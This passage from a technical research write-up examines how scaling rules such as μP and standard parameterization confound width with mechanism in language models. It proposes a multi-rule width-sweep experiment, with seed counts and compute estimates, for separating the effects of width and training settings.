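The attention multiplier can matter even when the head size is fixed, as it did for Kalra and Barkeshli. In Lingle's runs with heads of dimension 128, using 1/√d raised the loss, and the best learning rate for the narrowest model no longer transferred to wider models. It transferred again when the runs used higher numerical precision and the results were averaged over three random seeds.

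### Steadier learning rates without better loss

*Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (Brüel Gabrielsson, 2026) reports a clear negative result from comparing μP with a default initialization at four model sizes, from about 10 million to 500 million parameters. The models predict a shopper's next action, such as a click or purchase, from earlier ones.

Under μP, the best learning rate varied twofold across sizes, compared with fivefold under the default. But the default reached a lower training loss at every size, by 0.68 to 0.92 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Other versions of μP, including one with layer-by-layer scaling, also did worse than the default.

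The gap was 0.92 nats at the smallest size and 0.68 at the largest. Since it was already present at the smallest size, it may come more from the base settings than from how μP scales them. The result shows that a model can be poorly trained even when the learning rate is stable, but not that μP generally harms training.

Lingle found the opposite ranking in language models, where μP transformers without trainable normalization gains outperformed SP transformers with them, so the comparison changed the gains as well as the parameterization. Adding trainable gains to the μP models stopped the best learning rate from transferring and made the largest models perform worse. In another kind of model, *LpWM* reports that learning rates transferred across widths with occasional exceptions.

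### Mixtures of experts

Many recent language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A designer can scale such a model by changing its width, the size of each expert, the number of experts, or the number active for each token. In *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026) derived μP rules for three combinations of these changes.

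μP behaved broadly as expected when the number of experts stayed fixed. When it grew along with the width, larger models often performed worse and the best learning rate shifted. This happened even after extensive tuning of the small models, with at least 15,625 runs for each combination of parameterization and way of scaling.

This happens because the model averages expert outputs. Contributions from the experts' random initial weights point in unrelated directions, so their average shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of active experts. Direct updates to the experts' output weights share a direction, so their average keeps its size. Going from 8 active experts to 128 would shrink the random part to a quarter of its size but leave the learned part unchanged. If the experts have a fixed size, the signals that pass through their initial output weights shrink too, so feature learning nearly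 vanishes early in training and takes many steps to recover.

These models still satisfy μP's formal conditions, which require features to change by a constant amount at some point in training, not at every step. For experts of fixed size, Vankadara and colleagues restore the balance by multiplying the initial variance of the experts' output weights by M. When the experts also grow, they give all the experts in a layer the same initial weights and rely on the router to make them diverge. In their tests, both changes restored learning-rate transfer and steady improvement with scale.

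The second remedy complicates interpretability research because experts that begin as copies may specialize differently from experts with independent starting weights. The remedy that stabilizes feature learning could therefore influence which mechanism forms, but no one appears to have tested whether it does.

### What to measure

To track each layer's updates throughout training, an experimenter can regularly pass the same inputs through the layer before and after one optimizer step, then divide the change in its output by the output's size. Holding the inputs fixed isolates the layer's effective update. The embedding needs its own measurement, and measurements must continue late into the run, when the effect of standard weight decay appears.

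The size of each training step doesn't determine how far features move over a whole run. If each of 10,000 steps changes the features by 0.1% of their initial size, the total change is ten times that size when the steps all point the same way, but only about 10% of it when their directions are random. Comparing each layer's kernel with its initial value captures the accumulated change. Experimenters should also track how much attention patterns vary between the heads in a layer, because kernels can miss this variation.

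A short search over learning rate and weight decay at each width shows whether the transferred settings still give close to the lowest loss. If they don't, a missing or late circuit may simply reflect poor training at that width.

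## What does "caused by scale itself" mean when training settings must change with size?

"Caused by scale itself" has at least three meanings, and scale can cause a change of mechanism in one sense but not in another. Someone predicting how the next model built by the same rule will behave needs a different meaning from someone explaining why the mechanism changed.

### Two paths from size to mechanism

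The causal graph has four variables: model size, training settings, feature-learning strength and mechanism. The direct path is a single arrow from size to mechanism, because a larger network can hold computations that a smaller one can't. The indirect path runs from size to training settings, then to feature-learning strength, then to mechanism. Size affects the settings because developers choose the learning rate by model size. Another arrow runs directly from size to feature-learning strength, because the same Adam learning rate moves a hidden unit further in a wider network.

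The arrow from size to the settings represents a human choice, while the other arrows depend on how networks train. This choice is the scaling rule, a function g that gives the settings g(n) for each size n.

### Why a suite's data cannot separate the paths

Suppose a researcher scores some property of a mechanism in every model of a suite, such as the accuracy lost after disabling certain heads, and fits the equation

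score = a + b · log n + c · log η

where n is the width, η is the learning rate and the logarithms are to base 10. The coefficient b is the effect of a tenfold greater width at the same learning rate, and c is the effect of a tenfold higher learning rate at the same width. If the suite's rule is η = k·n⁻ʳ, the learning rate drops out:

score = (a + c · log k) + (b − rc) · log n

The data determine only the combination b − rc. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, r is 0.92. If the measured slope is 0.46, each of these pairs fits equally well:

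| b (width) | c (learning rate) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0 | Width produces the whole trend |
| 0 | −0.50 | The falling learning rate produces the whole trend |
| 0.92 | 0.50 | The falling learning rate hides half the effect of width |
| −0.46 | −1.00 | Width lowers the score, but the falling learning rate reverses the trend |

Adding more models built by the same rule wouldn't help, because they would lie on the same line.

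Epidemiologists have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, since any two of these determine the third. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows that one can add any slope to the age and birth-year effects and subtract it from the calendar-year effect without changing the fit. A constraint forces a single answer but builds an assumption into it. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* cites one constrained analysis whose method could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Leaving a variable out is also a constraint, because it sets that variable's coefficient to zero. Anyone who reads a plot of some mechanism against model size as the effect of size alone is therefore assuming that c is zero.

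Pythia's learning rates don't follow an exact power of width, so a regression on its eight models would give separate estimates for width and learning rate, but poor ones. The correlation between log width and log learning rate is −0.96, which makes the standard error of each coefficient about 3.5 times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated. The estimates would also depend on the few models that depart from that trend. The 1.0B and 1.4B models, for example, have the same width and different learning rates, but they also differ in depth and head dimension, so an effect of depth could appear as an effect of learning rate. Adding depth and head dimension would mean estimating five coefficients from eight models.

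### Three effects of size

Let M(n, T) be the score of a mechanism in a network of size n trained with settings T. The total effect of size under a rule g is

M(n₂, g(n₂)) − M(n₁, g(n₁))

A suite measures this directly, apart from variation between random seeds.

The effect with feature-learning strength held fixed is

M(n₂, T₂) − M(n₁, T₁)

where the experimenter chooses T₁ and T₂ so that both networks have the same strength, s. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls a quantity of this kind a controlled direct effect. Its value can depend on the level at which the experimenter fixes the intermediate variable. Pearl's example is a treatment that works only in combination with aspirin, so a trial that fixes aspirin intake at zero finds no effect. In the same way, if a circuit needs both a wide network and strong feature learning, a comparison at low s would suggest that width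 doesn't matter.

The method of fixing s matters too. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) defines a direct effect relative to a regime, which is a procedure for setting the intermediate variable. The procedure stays the same while the treatment changes. An experimenter could equalize the total movement of two networks' kernels by adjusting either the output scale or the learning rate. The two methods might divide that movement differently between the embedding and the hidden layers, and so give different results.

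The third quantity compares networks that are each at their best. If T\*(n) is the combination of settings that gives the lowest loss at size n, the tuned effect is

M(n₂, T\*(n₂)) − M(n₁, T\*(n₁))

This is the total effect under one particular rule, tuning every size separately. The rule avoids training any size with badly chosen settings, but the result depends on which settings the search includes.

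*Spectral Reach* makes versions of both comparisons. The learning rates of its language models came from separate grid searches, so comparing those models approximates the tuned effect. Two of them are 512 units wide, but the one with 8 layers has a learning rate of 0.0006 and the one with 18 layers has a rate of 0.0003. Comparing the image classifiers trained under μP is meant to measure the effect with feature learning fixed. Both effects moved spectral position in the same direction, though on different tasks.

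### A case where the effects disagree

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) varied width n and output scale α independently, with α ranging over 11 orders of magnitude. They trained fully connected networks to sort pictures of clothing into two groups. In the earlier derivation, which uses the same α, feature movement per step is proportional to 1/(α√n). How much the neural tangent kernel changed during training depended almost entirely on α√n.

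They also averaged the outputs of 20 networks to reduce the noise from random initialization. With α√n fixed, the test error of this average was essentially the same at every width. Single networks improved with width, but only because their outputs varied less from one initialization to the next.

In earlier experiments with α fixed, by contrast, the error of the averaged networks reached its minimum at some finite width and then rose. Geiger and colleagues, who cite these experiments, attribute the rise to wider networks becoming lazy at constant α.

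| Effect of width | How α changes with width | Error of the averaged networks |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect under a constant-α rule | Constant | Eventually rises |
| Feature-learning strength fixed | Falls as 1/√n | Hardly changes |
| Each width tuned | Best value at each width | Probably hardly changes |

The last row is an inference. The error curves for different widths line up when plotted against α√n, so the best α should also fall as 1/√n.

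Even the direction of the total effect depends on the task. Fully connected networks usually did better in the lazy regime, but a convolutional network did better in the feature-learning regime on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. If α is held constant, two experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether extra width helps, even though both are mostly seeing a change of regime.

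In a transformer, the tuned effect can also differ from the effect with feature learning fixed, because no single learning rate keeps every layer's movement constant. These examples concern error rates, but the same disagreement can affect internal computation. In Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks, the dynamics on the flip-flop task became more alike as width increased under μP, but less alike under SP.

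### Is the scaling rule a mediator or a confound?

Developers of SP models nearly always lower the learning rate as models grow, so one can object that the lower rate is part of what scaling means. On this view, the learning rate is a mediator, a variable through which size has its effect, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

Standard statistical usage supports the objection. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) compare six definitions and recommend one that includes only variables fixed before the exposure, or at least not influenced by it. Under that definition, a learning rate that developers choose because of a model's size isn't a confounder.

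For prediction, the objection is correct. Pearl describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. To predict how much the drug will help people who keep their present habits, we need its total effect, including the effect of the aspirin. Similarly, to predict which heads will matter in a 30-billion-parameter model built by Pythia's rule, a researcher should extrapolate the trend in the suite without adjusting for the learning rate. The rule has to extend to the new size, though, and Pythia's table gives little guidance on how, because its 6.9B and 12B models use the same learning rate.

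The total effect is much less useful for models built by another rule. In another of Pearl's examples, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a stable biological relationship that researchers can apply to other populations.

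Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, derive a formula for such cases. Let x be the treatment, z the intermediate variable and y the outcome, and let an asterisk mark the new population. If the populations differ only in how z responds to x, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | x)

where the sum runs over the values of z, and do(x) means that an experimenter sets x instead of merely observing it. The first factor comes from the original experiment and the second from observations of the new population.

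For model suites, x is the size, z the feature-learning strength and y the mechanism. Suppose the small model in an SP suite has a strength of 1 and the large model has 0.5, and a developer then trains a large model under μP with a strength of 1. The formula requires the mechanism of a large model at strength 1, but the SP suite contains no such model. The formula also assumes that the settings affect the mechanism only through z and that the suites don't differ in other ways, such as their data.

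The objection also fails when the goal is explanation. The claim that function-vector heads matter more in larger models because those models have more capacity is about the direct path, and the total effect alone can't support it.

Whether the learning rate is a mediator depends on what it means to change a model's size. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reviews a similar argument about obesity. Hernán and Taubman hold that the effect of a given body-mass index is ill defined, because exercise and liposuction could produce the same index but different mortality. The review objects that, by this standard, epidemiologists could no longer study obesity as a cause. This objection applies less to neural networks, because an experimenter can specify exactly how to make one larger.

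If making a model larger means having a laboratory build a larger one in its usual way, the learning rate is a mediator. It can equally mean changing only the width in a configuration file, with the learning rate left as it was. The developers' table of model settings is then a common cause of the width and the learning rate in a released suite, and the learning rate is a confounder even by VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition. Feature-learning strength is a mediator in both cases, because width affects it directly.

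### Loss curves depend on the rule too

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its size, data or computation grows. Each point on the curve comes from a model trained with particular settings, so the curve reflects those settings as well as size.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, show how much those settings can matter. Two well-known studies had disagreed about how the best model size grows with the computation available, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.88, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.5. Porian and colleagues reproduced the first result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the method step by step on two datasets:

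| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Choose batch size, learning rate and an Adam averaging constant by model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first correction concerns accounting, but the other two change how the models train. Together they move the exponent from about 0.7 to about 0.5. With a hundredfold increase in computation, the best model would then be 10 times as large instead of 25 times. The training corrections lowered the loss substantially at small scales and only slightly at large ones, so part of the original trend came from badly trained small models.

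Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report a difference between SP and μP. They trained small transformers on educational web text and fitted the loss at a fixed amount of data as

loss = E + A · N⁻ᵖ

where N is the number of parameters, including embeddings, and E, A and p are fitted constants. The exponent p describes how quickly the loss falls with model size, and differs from the exponent in Porian and colleagues' table. Averaged over several amounts of data, p was 0.354 for two-layer SP models, 0.501 for two-layer μP models and 0.506 for four-layer μP models. Tenfold more parameters would leave 44% of the loss above the floor E in the SP models and 32% in the two-layer μP models.

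This comparison doesn't isolate the parameterization. The SP models read passages of 100 tokens in batches of 512, while the μP models read 50 tokens in batches of 100, so an SP batch held about ten times as much text. Barkeshli and colleagues call the result preliminary. The exponent also depends on how one fits the curve. For six Pythia models, leaving out the constant E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two, which is more than the gap between SP and μP.

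Tuning each size separately wouldn't necessarily isolate the effect of size. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a better search over optimizers and settings could substantially change the scaling law if models of different sizes respond to it differently. A perfect search at each size might even remove the power law, because small models are often limited by what training finds rather than by what they can represent.

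The rule matters less with some optimizers. Everett and colleagues also tested parameter scaling, which makes each update proportional to the current size of the weights, and found that all the parameterizations they compared then behaved similarly as width grew. The lowest loss in any of their experiments came from NTP with parameter-scaled Adam, although theory associates NTP with lazy training. Pythia's configuration files list ordinary Adam, so these results are weak evidence that parameterization matters little for Pythia.

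## What experiment would separate width from the scaling rule?

Repeating a width sweep under several scaling rules would separate the effect of width from that of the rule, if all the rules produce the same model at one width. Differences between models of the same larger width would then come from the rules. No one appears to have done this for a circuit in language models, so the design below is a proposal. A test that changes only the training settings of a small model could come first, since it would need much less compute.

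### One sweep under four scaling rules

Every model has 12 layers and a head dimension of 64, so the models with widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 have 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads per layer. All models see the same text in the same order, in 10,000 batches of about 2.1 million tokens, as in Pythia. These 21 billion tokens should be enough for several mechanisms to form, because van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyPythias* that many of Pythia's known circuits appear between 2 and 10 billion tokens.

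The base width is 256. The experimenter tunes the learning rate there once and then widens the model under four rules:

- **Shared-rate SP** uses one learning rate for all layers and lowers it as 1/n.
- **Fast-embedding SP** lowers the rates of the hidden and output layers as 1/n but keeps those of the embedding and LayerNorm constant.
- **μP** follows the full μP rule.
- **Tuned SP** uses one learning rate for all layers, found by a new search at each width.

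The table gives each setting at width 2,048 as a multiple of its value at width 256.

| Setting | Shared-rate SP | Fast-embedding SP | μP | Tuned SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and LayerNorm learning rate | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | From search |
| Hidden and output learning rate | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | From search |
| Embedding initial variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden initial variance | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
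| Output initial variance | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

In Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments, the attention multiplier always differed between SP and μP, so their SP and μP models never coincided. *Tensor Programs V* avoids this by writing the μP multiplier as √d₀/d, where d is the head dimension and d₀ is its value in the base model. In this experiment, d and d₀ are both 64, so the multiplier is 1/8 under every rule.

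Once μP and fast-embedding SP use the same attention multiplier, they differ only in the initial variance of the output layer. *Tensor Programs V* recommends initializing the output layer at zero because the best settings of narrow and wide models then match more closely. Zero initialization would make the two rules identical in this experiment, so the output weights should start at random values.

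Fast-embedding SP might be unstable. When Kalra and Barkeshli raised only LayerNorm's learning rate in SP, the models eventually reached the best loss of any combination at large widths, but training became erratic. A few trial runs at width 2,048 would show whether training also becomes erratic when the embedding learns faster. If so, the experimenter can lower LayerNorm's learning rate in proportion to 1/n, a change that made almost no difference under μP.

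The simplest rule for weight decay is to choose each layer's λ so that ηλ is the same for all layers and widths. Decay per step then stays constant, and the scaling rules differ only in learning rates and initialization. Pythia appears to have used a constant λ instead, so an extra set of shared-rate SP runs with constant λ would show whether weaker decay in wider models also matters. The drawback of equal ηλ is that, by Kosson and colleagues' analysis, the embedding's relative updates would become similar under all the scaling rules once weight decay and gradient updates balance. The experiment would therefore mainly test differences that arise early in training.

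The learning-rate schedule should have a long constant phase. Kalra and Barkeshli, for example, used 20% warmup, 60% constant and 20% decay. Under Pythia's cosine schedule, two checkpoints from different steps also have different learning rates, which can affect internal measurements. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the speed at which representations of grammar and meaning changed roughly followed the learning rate, peaking near the end of warmup and then falling.

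### How many seeds

Five seeds for each combination of width and rule would be a reasonable minimum. Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 new models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M. Average accuracy varied little between seeds, but individual answers varied much more. On multiple-choice questions, two seeds of the same size agreed with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Models that perform equally well can therefore differ in ways that might affect a mechanism score.

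Two of the ten 410M runs and none of the 40 smaller runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and lower final accuracy. If one run in five were an outlier, the chance that most runs for a given width and rule were outliers would be 20% with one seed, 10% with three and 6% with five. Two outliers in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The number of seeds also determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suppose a mechanism score runs from 0 to 100 and has a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rules at the 5% significance level if the true difference were about 15 points with three seeds per rule, 10 with five, or 7 with ten.

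The standard deviation of 5 is an assumption. An experimenter could replace it with a measured value before training anything by scoring the ten released seeds at 160M and at 410M. At 160M, three runs vary only the data and three vary only the initial weights. Scoring these would show how much each source contributes to the noise, and so how much noise the experimenter could remove by giving all four rules the same data order and the same random draws for a given seed.

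The widest models may vary most between seeds, so it would be risky to save money by using fewer seeds for them. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted the checkpoints of each run into five states by statistics of their weights. All the 160M runs left the first state at about step 2,000. The 410M runs left it at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 23,000 steps, even with the two outliers excluded.

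The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. With only five seeds, that threshold would flag nothing, because no value can be more than 1.8 sample standard deviations from the mean. A limit on the size of loss spikes would work better. Since some scaling rules may cause more spikes than others, the experimenter should report results with and without the flagged runs.

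### What to measure

A coordinate check over the first few training steps can test the implementation. The embedding's movement should fall eightfold from width 256 to 2,048 under shared-rate SP and stay level under μP. *Tensor Programs V* proposes another quick check. Under μP, a wider model should match or beat a narrower one throughout training, so a wide model that falls clearly behind early on suggests a bug.

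The experimenter should also track each layer's update size and total kernel change throughout training, to check how well μP holds feature learning fixed.

**Loss.** The loss on held-out text shows how far each model has progressed. It also shows whether a rule simply trains wide models badly.

**Mechanism.** The score should measure how much of a behaviour passes through a known route. Tigges and colleagues did this for the John-and-Mary task with path patching, which replaces the signal that one group of components sends to another with the signal from an altered prompt. The same ratio gives a score for each step of a circuit:

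score = 100 × (effect of patching the expected heads) / (effect of patching every component that could supply the same signal)

The best main task is copying a repeated sequence, because small models can do it. The expected heads are the ones that attend to the previous token and send their signal to the induction heads. The score is the share of the induction heads' useful input that comes from these previous-token heads. A low score would mean the model gets this information another way. The John-and-Mary task can provide further scores in models wide enough to learn it.

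The experimenter should identify heads by what they do rather than where they are. Trott found that previous-token heads appeared at consistent times across seeds but in different places. In the 14M model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Tigges and colleagues included a head if it scored above 10% on a test of its function and removing it hurt performance. The experimenter should apply the same thresholds at every width and use separate prompts for selecting heads and scoring them.

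Disabling random heads in the same layers provides a control, but a single random choice of heads can give a misleading result. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated such a control with eight more random choices in each of several models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia 1.0B, the result depended mostly on which heads the random choice included. The study recommends at least five choices when the control has a large or unexpected effect. These choices are in addition to the five training seeds.

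The experimenter should make every comparison both at equal steps and at equal loss. Step 8,000 is convenient for the equal-step comparison because the constant phase of the schedule ends there. The equal-loss comparison can use the width-256 model's loss at that step as its target. Each wider model should reach this loss earlier, and the experimenter scores the saved checkpoint nearest to that point. If results under two scaling rules differ at equal steps but not at equal loss, one rule probably delays the mechanism without replacing it.

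### An example with invented numbers

The scores in this example are invented. Each is an average over five seeds at step 8,000.

| Scaling rule | Score at width 256 | Score at width 2,048 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-rate SP | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Fast-embedding SP | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| μP | 80 | 68 | −12 |
| Tuned SP | 80 | 56 | −24 |

Subtracting the change under μP from the change under shared-rate SP gives the difference in differences:

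(50 − 80) − (68 − 80) = −30 + 12 = −18

A researcher who had only the shared-rate SP models would report that the score falls by 30 points as width grows. In this example, the score still falls by 12 points when the models follow μP, so the other 18 points come from the SP rule.

All four rules use the same models at width 256, so the score of 80 cancels out. The result is the difference between the two rules at width 2,048, and noise in the narrow models doesn't affect it. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 25 points for this difference and about 5 to 19 points for the 12-point change under μP.

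Keeping the embedding and LayerNorm learning rates constant in SP recovers 15 of the 18 points, so slow learning in those parts would be the main cause of the gap. The remaining 3-point gap between fast-embedding SP and μP is too small to distinguish from noise.

Suppose that, at equal loss, the wide models score 45 under shared-rate SP and 47 under μP. The gap between the rules shrinks from 18 points at equal steps to 2, so the SP rule mostly delays the mechanism. But the change with width under μP grows from 12 points to 33, because the wide μP model reaches the target loss early, before the mechanism has fully formed. An effect of width can therefore depend heavily on whether we compare models at the same step or the same loss.

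### What each result would show

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The score changes with width under shared-rate SP but not under μP | The SP rule produces the trend over this range of widths |
| The score changes equally under both | The trend doesn't depend on the differences between SP and μP |
| The score changes more under shared-rate SP | Both width and the SP rule contribute |
| The score changes only under μP | The SP rule masks an effect of width |
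| The score moves in opposite directions | The SP rule reverses an effect of width |
| Fast-embedding SP matches μP, but shared-rate SP doesn't | Slow learning in the embedding or LayerNorm is responsible |
| Tuned SP matches μP, but shared-rate SP doesn't | Careful tuning at each width would remove the problem |
| The rules differ at equal steps but not at equal loss | The rule changes the timing of the mechanism |
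| The score never changes | Neither factor matters here, or the score is too insensitive |

The second result wouldn't prove that capacity causes the trend, because the widest models also have eight times as many heads as the narrowest, which could affect how heads are selected. Comparisons between rules at one width avoid this problem because those models have the same number of heads, but comparisons across widths under a single rule are still affected.

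The last result would need a check that the score can detect a real difference. One option is to train a few small models on a task that requires a different mechanism and confirm that their scores fall.

### A cheaper test at fixed size

The least compute-intensive test is to train a small model with the learning rate of a larger model in its suite. Pythia 160M is a good choice because it learns the John-and-Mary task and already has ten seeds trained with its usual settings, which can serve as the control group. The experimenter would train new copies on the same data orders, starting from the released step-0 weights, with the 12B model's peak learning rate of 0.00012 instead of 0.0006.

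If the mechanism shifts, the lower learning rate alone is enough to change it in a model of this size. But the test overstates the effect in the real 12B model, because that model's greater width offsets the lower rate in the hidden layers.

*Tensor Programs V* describes a way to correct for this by treating the wide SP model as the base and using μP to transfer its settings to a narrow model. In two-layer transformers, models of width 256 with transferred settings had loss curves of the same shape as the wide models' and became unstable at the same learning rates. The method has also helped diagnose training failures. When a model of width 8,192 diverged, a model of width 256 with its transferred settings diverged too, and the small model showed that the attention scores had grown out of control.

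This gives two versions of the test for Pythia. The settings below follow from the published widths and learning rates, assuming Pythia's weight decay was 0.1.

| Setting | Usual 160M | Lower rate everywhere | Imitation of 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and LayerNorm learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| Hidden and output learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.00012 | 0.0008 |
| Hidden and output weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
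| Output initial variance, relative to usual | 1 | 1 | 6.7 |

The hidden learning rate in the last column keeps the product of learning rate and width equal to that of the 12B model, and the weight decay value keeps the decay per step equal. The imitation does not copy the 12B model's depth or the smaller starting values of its embedding.

If the mechanism shifts in the imitation, the width-related part of Pythia's scaling rule can change the mechanism without any extra width. That would be direct evidence of the confound, but it wouldn't show how much of the trend across the suite the confound explains. If the mechanism doesn't shift, the rule could still matter in wider models, where more solutions may be available.

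The new runs could follow Pythia's original schedule but stop at step 20,000, because the control models have checkpoints every 1,000 steps to compare against. The first function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000, so the runs would be long enough to test whether the learning rate affects the balance between induction heads and function-vector heads.

### Using existing SP and μP models

A researcher can make a similar comparison without training any models by scoring the SP and μP versions of Cerebras-GPT, again subtracting the change with size in the μP models from the change in the SP models. The larger models were trained on more data, but the effect of the extra data cancels out if it is equal in both versions.

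The cancellation is less reliable here than in the proposed experiment, because the two versions may not match at any size. If the μP models' tuned settings raise the score by 10 points at every size, subtracting the changes removes those 10 points. But if they raise it by 10 points in small models and 20 in large ones, the extra 10 points look like an effect of the scaling rule. The same problem arises if SP and μP models respond differently to the extra data or depth of the larger models.

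Noise also limits this comparison. With only one run of each model, the difference in differences combines the noise of four runs. If each run has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference in differences is 10 points, so only differences of about 20 points or more would stand out. The comparison could suggest what to investigate further, but it couldn't settle the question.

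### What it would cost

Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Making predictions takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, and computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations. The parameter counts below assume a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and include the output layer but not the embedding, which is only a lookup.

The estimate assumes GPUs that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It includes five seeds per combination and a search over seven learning rates at each width.

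| Width | Parameters | Operations per run | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 12 | 23 |
| 512 | 64 million | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 27 | 150 |
| 1,024 | 203 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 27 | 478 |
| 2,048 | 707 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 27 | 1,668 |
| Total | | | 93 | About 2,300 |

Width 256 has fewer runs because all four rules share them. At width 2,048, seven learning rates spaced a factor of √2 apart would run from the base rate down to an eighth of it. This range includes the values that a 1/√n rule and a 1/n rule each predict, so the search would also give evidence of how SP's best learning rate scales. If the best rate is at either end of the range, the search should continue past that end.

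The formula leaves out the calculation of attention scores. With passages of 2,048 tokens, this adds up to about 14% at width 2,048 and 56% at width 256, where runs take little compute. Even so, the experiment would need only a small fraction of the roughly 160,000 GPU-hours Kalra and Barkeshli estimate for their study.

The fixed-size test needs even less compute. Training Pythia 160M for 20,000 steps takes about 22 GPU-hours, so training both versions with five seeds each would take about 220. Training the main experiment's models on Pythia's full 300 billion tokens would multiply that experiment's compute by about 14.

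### Base width, harder tasks and larger models

The choice of base width could affect the result, for example if the mechanism responds only when the embedding's learning rate falls below some threshold. Under shared-rate SP, that rate falls eightfold from width 256 to 2,048 whatever the base width, but the base determines the width at which the SP and μP models are identical. With a base of 1,024, narrower SP models would have higher embedding learning rates than their μP counterparts, and wider ones would have lower rates.

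*Tensor Programs V* found that settings generally transferred well from models with a width of at least 256, a depth of at least 4 and at least 5,000 training steps. A base width of 256 is therefore at the lower limit. Repeating the shared-rate SP and μP runs with a base width of 1,024 would test how much this choice matters. The tuned SP models of that width could serve as the new shared starting point, which would save some compute.

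Pythia 70M, which is 512 units wide, doesn't learn the John-and-Mary task, and the width-256 models in this experiment may not learn it either. The experimenter could still compare the rules at width 2,048, since that comparison doesn't use the narrow models' scores. But without those scores, there would be no change with width to explain. Starting the analysis at the narrowest width at which models reliably learn the task would solve this, but it would cover a smaller range of widths. If models learn the task under one rule but not another, the experimenter should report that result separately from the mechanism score.

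**Larger models.** The proposed widths span a factor of eight, compared with ten in the original Pythia suite, but the models are shallower than most of Pythia's and train on far less text. Some evidence suggests that small models may still be informative. Van der Wal and colleagues followed how well models of different sizes represented seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and found closely correlated trajectories across sizes from 14M to 410M. However, all those models followed Pythia's scaling rule, and the measures don't track circuits.

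To test whether the results extend to wider models, one could predict the scores at width 4,096 from the narrower models and then train models of that width. Each would have about 2.6 billion parameters and take roughly 230 GPU-hours, so training one seed under both shared-rate SP and μP would add about 460 GPU-hours. If the prediction fails, either the trend changes above width 2,048 or one of the two runs is an outlier. Mechanisms that appear only in much larger or deeper models, or late in a long training run, would need a separate experiment.
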